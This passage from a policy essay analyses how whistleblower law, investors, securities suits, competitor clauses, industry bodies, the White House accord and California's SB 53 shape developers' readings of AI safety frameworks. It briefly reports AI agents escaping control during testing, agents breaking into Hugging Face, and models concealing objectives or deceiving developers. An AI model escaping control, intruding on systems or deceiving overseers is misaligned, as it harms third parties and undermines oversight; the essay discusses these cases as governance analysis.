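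Protection under SB 53 also depends on who receives the report. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't expressly protect going to the press or an advocacy group, even in an emergency. Outside researchers such as Greenblatt aren't on the list, so the law probably wouldn't have protected the Signal chats, whatever they contained. Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive look closer to protected reports, but a proposal about future model designs doesn't obviously disclose a violation or an existing danger.

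The act does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, which leaves out many of the people who test models. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors every quarter. If the two employees who warned about monitoring had used such a channel to report a qualifying danger or violation, the executives could not properly have kept it from the board. But the person may not stay anonymous, because few people work on any one threshold and the law doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who made the report.

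The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. An employee can seek damages or a court order, and the law can shift the burden of proof to the employer. The company would then have to explain a dismissal in court, even if it had declined to explain it publicly.

A protected report may still achieve little. If it concerns a catastrophic risk but no violation, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

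Experience with fraud suggests that protection alone may not persuade many more people to speak. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection for employees who report fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect. Their data end in 2004, so an effect had little time to appear. The healthcare figures are stronger evidence for rewards, which SB 53 does not offer. Even if California added the 30% share available in federal fraud cases, SB 53's $1 million cap on penalties would limit a reward to $300,000 per violation. That may not be enough for a researcher with valuable shares to risk a career. Much larger rewards might be enough, but they would also give staff a reason to report ordinary disagreements about wording as breaches.

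## Do investors tighten or loosen the reading?

Investors know less than employees about how a developer reads its safety commitments, but a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for chips and data centres depends on their money. An accident, a lawsuit or a loss of public trust would cost them money, so they have some reason to want caution. But they also gain from an early release, and other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. So far, investors have mainly used their influence to affect who controls AI developers and how much profit investors can keep. There is no public record of an investor demanding a stricter reading of a safety framework.

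### When a harmful release pays

An invented example shows how far shareholders' interests can diverge from everyone else's. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend six months improving its safeguards. Releasing now would bring shareholders an extra $3 billion and customers $2 billion in benefits. It would also carry a 2% chance of an accident causing $400 billion of harm, of which shareholders would bear $30 billion through compensation and lost business.

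| | Shareholders | Society, including shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm | 2% × $30 billion = $0.6 billion | 2% × $400 billion = $8 billion |
| Result | Gains $2.4 billion | Loses $3 billion |

With these figures, shareholders would want the release unless the chance of an accident exceeded 10%, while society should refuse it above 1.25%. If the release depends on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, shareholders have reason to welcome a lenient reading that allows it.

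Investors would change their minds if they bore more than $150 billion of the harm. Owners can lose only what their shares are worth, so a loss that large is possible at a trillion-dollar company but not at a small start-up. Growth therefore gives investors more reason for caution, although it also makes each month of delay more expensive.

Investors who own a little of everything may be more cautious still. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the developer, and the other companies receive half of the customers' benefits and suffer half of the harm to outsiders. The fund would gain $40 million from the release and expect to lose $43 million, so it should narrowly oppose the release. But the fund would have to know that the chance of an accident was 2%. It would probably get that estimate from the developer, and a generous reading would make the risk look lower.

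### What investors have done

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023. Reuters reported that other investors were considering suing the board that had fired him.

OpenAI used to cap investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and the nonprofit would get anything above the cap. A cap makes a dangerous gamble less attractive to investors because it limits what they gain if the gamble succeeds, but this one was so high that it may have changed little. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. Investors had pushed for a restructuring. SoftBank disclosed that a $40 billion funding round it was leading could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The nonprofit kept control largely because two attorneys general insisted on it.

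OpenAI's need for money has since become more pressing. It filed for an initial public offering in June 2026 but now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and investors had offered less than it expected. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

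*OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, attributes much of OpenAI's slow growth since September to the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Annualized revenue in November was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. Investors told the Journal they had grown more concerned about its financial health. An executive deciding whether the next model has crossed a threshold will know that a delay could hurt both the fundraising and the listing.

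Developers do not always give in to that pressure. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, while it was trying to raise the $30 billion. Neither report attributes investors' later reluctance to that decision.

Shareholders of listed technology companies can put questions about AI to a vote, but the proposals have failed. In December 2023, about 21% of the votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on AI-generated misinformation. Similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2024 received less support, and outside shareholders could not have passed them because the founders of both companies hold a majority of the votes. These proposals were about misinformation rather than catastrophic risk, but a shareholder could use the same procedure to ask Alphabet whether Google ran the evaluations its framework required before releasing Deep Think.

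### Who can put pressure on Anthropic now?

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale to companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By early December the shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 and then recovered to 45% above it.

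Most of those investors have little say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
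| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, currently four of seven |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

Outside shareholders cannot replace the board, whether they find management too cautious or too reckless. This protects a strict reading of the commitments from investors who want a faster release, but it also prevents a safety-minded pension fund from forcing the company to adopt a strict reading. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust's independence depends on people who often have much of their own wealth in the company.

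Selling restrictions affect how soon insiders can profit from a higher share price. The co-founders may have to wait up to a year, so their wealth would depend on what happens after the next few releases. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

Investors can also put pressure on the company by withholding money it needs. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. But it held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. It could probably afford to delay a model by several months, but a pause of several years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, would be much harder to finance.

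Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives shareholders an unusual way to press for caution. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company can sue to enforce the duty if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. $2 million is a tiny stake in Anthropic, so an investor could buy enough shares to bring a case. Winning would be difficult because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. People harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce this duty unless they own shares.

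### What does the prospectus reveal about safety?

The filing includes 93 pages of risk factors, which are warnings about what could hurt the company and its investors. In them, Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will recognise every capability it should restrict (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also warns that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned with its intentions "may decline" because models have become better at concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

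These admissions usefully confirm to investors that safety decisions depend on judgement, but they don't show how Anthropic reached any particular finding. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus because the existing one has little about the risks to everyone else. The gap exists because a prospectus is written for investors and covers harm to outsiders mainly for its effect on the business.

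Anthropic's warnings also give investors mixed reasons to care about a fair reading. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company's warning that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could seriously damage its business. The company adds that regulators have used its disclosures to demand more of it than of less transparent competitors, and could do so again. An investor who believed both warnings would want fewer accidents, but might also want fewer public findings that a model is dangerous.

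### Can shareholders sue over a safety promise?

Investors who buy shares in a listed company can sue if it misled them. They don't have to show that the company intended to deceive them if the registration statement contained factual errors, but for most later statements they must show that it acted knowingly or recklessly. A team that sincerely convinced itself of a generous reading of the company's safety commitments would usually be safe from claims about those later statements.

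A threshold finding is also largely an opinion, which is harder to challenge than a fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a pharmacy company's registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, a developer might mislead investors if it said that no model had crossed a threshold but hid that its own testers disagreed. Anthropic's investors would struggle to claim that the company hid METR's doubts about automated research, because METR had published them two weeks before the listing.

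Securities law can force companies to be more candid about past incidents. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for warning that privacy failures might harm its business without disclosing one it had already discovered. OpenAI reportedly lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so it would take a legal risk if its prospectus described such escapes only as a possibility.

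Boeing's case shows that companies can face liability for misleading safety statements, though it may come late. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, after a crash in 2018 Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. Boeing did not admit the charges. The settlement came nearly four years after that crash, and a second crash had killed 157 people in the meantime.

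The threat of a lawsuit could also make safety promises vaguer. If a developer promises a named safeguard by a certain date, investors can check whether it kept its word. Courts often treat general assurances, such as "safety is a priority," as too vague for investors to rely on. A company's lawyers therefore have reason to prefer phrases like "appropriate safeguards" and to add warnings. There is no evidence that this has happened in AI. Anthropic made its framework less specific nine months before it listed, but nothing public shows that fear of shareholder lawsuits was the reason.

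On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone and wanted the whole industry to slow down together. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would finish its safety checks before each step. But he did not say what evidence would justify confidence or who would judge it, so an investor would struggle to prove that he had broken the promise.

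### Could insurers or customers demand proof?

An insurer could make coverage depend on evidence that a developer had followed its framework, and it would lose money if it accepted a weak argument. But Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. An insurer that agreed to pay at most $1 billion would lose the same amount from a $2 billion accident as from a $400 billion one, so it would have good reason to prevent ordinary failures but less reason to investigate the extreme risks that safety frameworks are meant to address.

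Large customers have more immediate power. Two of them bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, so either could ask for an outside review as a condition of its contract. But customers mostly want protection from harm to themselves, and a contract that makes the developer pay for such harm may satisfy them without any review of a threshold finding. There is no public evidence that a customer has made a purchase conditional on how a developer reads its framework.

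The best-known customer demand came from the Pentagon, which wanted Anthropic to loosen its restrictions and allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is still fighting that designation in court. The dispute concerned limits on use rather than a capability threshold, but it shows that a developer can refuse a powerful customer despite serious consequences. It also gave other customers a reason to worry about relying on Anthropic, and the company warned investors that some might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections.

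## Do rival companies' conduct and shared norms help?

Rival developers rarely expose each other's self-serving readings in public, even though they understand each other's safety tests better than most investors or customers do and may gain when a competitor loses the public's trust. Advocacy groups raised most of the known disputes over safety frameworks. A rival sees little beyond what the other company publishes, and a developer that attacks someone else's reading invites scrutiny of its own readings.

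Companies have had more influence by setting an example. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track. Once one company adopts a practice, others find it harder to argue that it is unworkable. Embarrassment can work faster, as when Altman matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators within a day, although OpenAI then delivered less of it.

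Rivals could also inspect each other directly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed in September 2026 that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had tried a limited version in 2025, when each tested the other's public models.

Comparison with rivals can also lower standards. A company that would be embarrassed to drop a safeguard on its own can point to a rival that never had it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written some form of this argument into their frameworks. We call such a provision a competitor clause.

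### What do the competitor clauses allow?

OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area such as cybersecurity if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025), but these conditions make it stricter than it first sounds. As far as we can tell, OpenAI has never announced such a change.

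OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group can rely on public evidence, and the conditions in the competitor clause don't apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact it. A rival's lax practices could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

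Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, the company presented its protections as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's policy lets the company argue that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create. But Anthropic also promises in the policy to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at similar cost.

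| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Anthropic relies on marginal risk, or a rival has better safeguards at similar cost |
| Who judges | OpenAI | Google | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
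| What the company must disclose | The change, and evidence that it is still more protective than the rival | Nothing specific | If the industry's risk is high, a comparison with rivals and its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation |
| Effect on safeguards | Can lower them, but not to the rival's level | Can lower them | Can lower or raise them |

The case for relaxing safeguards is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, blocking the request on a protected one achieves little. The argument is much weaker for accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage would have been just as great if another company had also been careless. But OpenAI's clause covers a whole capability area, which in cybersecurity includes safeguards against both misuse and models acting on their own. A fairer clause would apply only where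 a wrongdoer could switch to the rival's model.

Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose one careless developer creates a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe. Five others then relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.1 percentage points, which it considers too small to matter. Together they raise the chance to 1.5%. The rule that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because a developer can relax its safeguards and still be more protective than the least careful one.

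Anthropic's matching promise avoids that problem, since the most careful developer sets the standard. It is likely to help most with cheap improvements, such as a better classifier whose design a rival has published. The promise is limited to measures of "similar cost", so it excludes the expensive ones that companies have most reason to avoid. Anthropic also presumably judges both the cost and whether the rival's safeguards are better. We would still like other developers to copy the promise.

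### When does a promise to be careful sustain itself?

An invented example shows when two companies would keep a joint promise that no one enforces. Developers A and B each choose either to finish their safeguards before a release or to rush. If both finish, each earns $10 billion. If only one rushes, it takes customers from the other and earns $4 billion more, while the other earns $5 billion less. If both rush, neither takes the other's customers, but each earns an extra $1 billion from selling sooner.

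Rushing also makes an accident more likely, which would hurt both companies through lost trust and new restrictions. Let r be the loss each company expects if only one of them rushes. If both rush, each expects to lose 2r. The table shows profits in billions of dollars for three values of r. If B rushes and A waits, the profits are the reverse of those when A rushes and B waits.

| | r = 0.2 | r = 2 | r = 5 |
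|---|---|---|---|
| Both finish their safeguards | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| A rushes, B finishes | A 13.8, B 4.8 | A 12, B 3 | A 9, B 0 |
| Both rush | 10.6 each | 7 each | 1 each |
| Likely result | Both rush, and neither wants a joint promise | Both rush, although both would do better if neither did | Each finishes if it trusts the other to finish |

With r at $2 billion, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each earns more by rushing, but if both rush, both earn less than if both had waited. With these figures, the dilemma holds for r between $0.5 billion and $4 billion. Below that range, both companies prefer the race. Between $4 billion and $6 billion, a norm of finishing the safeguards sustains itself once each company trusts the other to follow it. Above $6 billion, each would finish them whatever the other did.

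A penalty can resolve the dilemma. If r = $2 billion and a company that rushes is certain to be fined, a fine above $2 billion would make waiting worthwhile if the other company also waits, and a fine above $4 billion would make it worthwhile whatever the other company does.

Repeated releases can have the same effect without a fine. Suppose that if A rushes once, B responds by rushing in every later round, and A does too. A gains $2 billion now but loses $3 billion in each later round. It should keep the promise if each round is worth at least 40% as much to it as the round before. But this only works if B can tell that A rushed, and if A doesn't think winning the current round would end the race for good.

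Self-serving readings make it hard for a company to tell whether a rival has kept a joint promise to follow safety frameworks. Rivals can see when a company breaks an agreed release date. But when a company decides that its model has not reached a threshold, rivals cannot see the evidence, so they cannot tell whether it rushed or made an honest and correct judgement. This makes the promise harder to sustain than a joint promise to do something visible, such as publish a report by a certain date.

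### Is the present race a prisoner's dilemma?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because most developers don't wish that everyone could slow down together and would go fast anyway. In the example, these are the companies that put r below $0.5 billion. A joint promise would not help them, since they don't want one. The remedy would be to convince them that the risk is larger or to make them bear more of it.

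Events since September 2026 suggest this no longer describes all of the leading companies. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among developers with government measures that shift incentives, which is what a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for. On 30 November Amodei went further and called for mandatory rules as the only way to ensure that every company complies, according to an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

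A company risks little by calling for a law that is unlikely to pass, and a large company may also want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Decisions that set back a company's own business are better evidence of what it believes. Ya Libnan reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither had a binding promise from its rivals, so each acted as though going ahead would be worse for it than the delay. But they may have had particular worries about those models, so these decisions don't show that either company is careful in general.

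Other companies fit Karnofsky's description better. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the warnings about AI irresponsible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. If he is right, r is high enough that nobody needs a joint promise, but if he is wrong, he may be underestimating it.

We think Karnofsky is right about the industry as a whole but less so about the leading companies. The difference may not help much in practice, because one unconvinced company can undermine a norm for the others. Suppose company A puts r at $5 billion and company B puts it at $0.2 billion. B will rush whatever A does. A expects this and rushes too, although it would have waited if it had a rival it trusted to do the same. Someone at A deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold then faces the same pressure as if A had never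 cared.

### Did companies keep their joint promises?

The first major test was a set of eight voluntary commitments that the White House began obtaining from leading AI companies in July 2023. They covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

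The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies could show in public, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories also mostly did not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights barely applied to them. The study is better evidence that nobody could check the promises than that companies broke half of them. The White House had created no way to monitor compliance.

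Wang and colleagues also had to write their own criteria, because the commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company behind that frontier could have argued that the commitments covered none of its models. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

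The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Peer pressure within the Forum may have helped. But its members were also among the largest and most closely watched AI companies, and they may have had more staff to write public reports.

The second test began in May 2024, when 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. METR has since counted twelve developers with such a policy, so a majority kept the promise to publish, though not all on time. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and finished its framework that August. This was progress for companies that had never published anything similar, and the shared deadline probably contributed to it.

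The companies also made a much harder promise at Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. That promise is hard to reconcile with a clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has none, or with Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. A developer could reply that it sets its own thresholds and may define them by marginal risk. No one has tested that reply, because no one has the job of interpreting the Seoul text. The companies did better on the promise whose deadline outsiders could check than on this one, which depends on a judgement about risk.

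### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries?

Chemical companies have tried self-regulation for much longer than AI developers. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US industry's trade association created Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and safety. Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996.

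King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's good name. Companies chose whether to join, so the study cannot prove that membership itself slowed their progress, but it does show that a prominent industry promise, made after a disaster that had damaged every company's reputation, was not enough to put members ahead. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of explicit sanctions, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

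Nuclear operators did much better, according to Joseph Rees in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, inspect and rate each plant. The institute does not publish the ratings, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at their meetings, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of the people best able to judge any excuses. A poor rating can also raise insurance costs.

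Peer pressure sometimes failed even there. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after operators were caught sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's board how poor the management was, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that the institute's influence depended partly on the regulator, which could close a plant if persuasion failed. The regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so we can't say how much of the industry's improvement was due to the institute.

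A serious accident at one AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them, as it could for nuclear operators. But American electricity companies mostly served separate areas, so they could teach each other how to run a plant without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a rival that inspected one of them in detail could learn how it trains its models. A neutral organisation with its own inspectors would suit them better than the nuclear industry's exchange of staff.

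AI developers could still copy the private comparison. Each would submit its threshold findings and supporting evidence to a neutral team, which would present its ratings to all the chief executives together. An executive whose staff had read an ambiguous result generously would have to defend that reading to people who had faced the same question. The nuclear record suggests this would work best if someone also had the authority to stop a release.

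### Would an industry standards body be any stronger?

The Frontier Model Forum brings developers together to share research and good practice, but as far as we can tell it has never publicly ruled on whether a member followed its own framework. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a more powerful organisation that would test the most advanced systems before release and be funded mostly by the industry. OpenAI later confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

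The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

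*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the plan, reports that the body would clarify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. Doing this case by case would limit self-serving readings, because a developer could no longer decide alone whether, for example, its misalignment safeguards depend on long-range autonomy. The body could also publish its answers, so the next developer would know the accepted reading before it had a release at stake.

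A serious weakness of the plan is that the new body may lack FINRA's authority. FINRA can fine or expel brokerage firms, brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order to provide it stalled for lack of support inside the administration, and the companies have not said what powers the new body would have, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李 adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the government's plan.

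Without legal backing, a company that disliked a ruling could leave the group. Punishing it may also be risky for the other members, because competition law restricts what rivals can do together against another company. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from that law so that developers can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that also lobby for new regulation, as Fladgate reports.

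Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. His suspicion has some basis, because the standards body's founders do not expect Meta or many developers of open models to be among the first companies assessed, yet the standards could later apply to them. A body that three companies pay for and design could write rules that suit their products, and might read its members' commitments as generously as the members do. Giving smaller developers and people outside the industry seats on its board would reduce both dangers.

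Its choice of staff will also matter. 李 lists Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, as possible scientific advisers, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Both understand the subject unusually well, but Christiano would need to recuse himself from any ruling on OpenAI.

### What did companies promise in the White House accord?

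On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is a single page and entirely voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
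- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure problems are resolved.

The accord's main achievement is that its members include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted stronger oversight. A member company that had no outside auditor or independent board committee now has to add one, and others will be able to see if it doesn't.

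It does much less about how companies interpret their commitments. The auditor is to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intended, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The four promises do not mention capability thresholds or require a company to follow its safety framework.

The accord also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor it is comfortable with. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and acknowledged that turning the promises into law may make sense as the technology develops. For now, a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the accord. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

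Officials and the companies added some dates on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then.

These promises have dates, which makes them easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments. Outsiders will be able to see whether Meta has named an auditor, and the other signatories can embarrass it if it hasn't. But the announced milestones do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings or the board committee's conclusions. If the companies keep those reports private, rivals won't know whose controls work.

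## What changes when the law enforces a published commitment?

A company that breaks the White House accord faces no penalty, but some governments have begun to make safety promises enforceable. Most of their laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about whether it has done so. These laws do not set how safe an AI model must be. The company still writes the commitments, but a court can now overrule its reading of them.

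This design suits legislators who cannot predict which tests or safeguards will make sense in two years. Its drawback is that a company is bound only by what its document promises. If the company promises to "consider" a safeguard, it can comply by considering the safeguard without adopting it.

### California's SB 53

California was the first state to pass such a law. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes SB 53 as the state's second attempt to regulate the largest AI companies, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a different bill in 2024. That bill would have imposed safety and testing obligations directly. According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, Newsom instead asked a working group to study the question, and its recommendations became the basis of SB 53.

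The act has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Of these, only developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must have a framework.

SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally. The law lets the company choose the thresholds. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

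Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under this act.

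Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. A developer can incur them by breaking its own framework, misleading the public about its compliance, or failing to publish or report what the act requires. Customers, rivals and advocacy groups cannot sue under the act, although employees can sue over retaliation.

When a framework is ambiguous, the developer's reading stands unless the attorney general challenges it and a court disagrees. No regulator gives rulings in advance. The act excuses an inaccurate statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but has no such exception for breaking the framework. OpenAI's account of what it had always meant by its rule on misalignment safeguards could therefore help it against a charge of misleading the public about GPT-5.3-Codex.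 That account would not be a complete defense to a charge of breaking the rule, because a court would first have to decide what the rule required.

No court has interpreted a safety framework, so it is unclear how a court would resolve an ambiguity in one. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour a strict reading. But they are reluctant to punish someone under a rule that did not give fair warning, which would favour the developer. If the second principle prevailed, a developer could benefit from having written its commitments unclearly.

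The fines are also small compared with what a developer can gain from a generous reading. In the earlier illustration, the gain was $500 million, and even under the strongest scrutiny the chance that a competent judge would see the evidence and reject the reading was 64%. With those figures, the expected penalty would exceed the gain only if the state could prove at least 782 separate violations, each with the maximum fine. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations when one doubtful reading governs months of work. The publicity from a lawsuit, and the internal documents it could bring to light, would probably worry a developer more than the fine.

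### What do New York and Illinois add?

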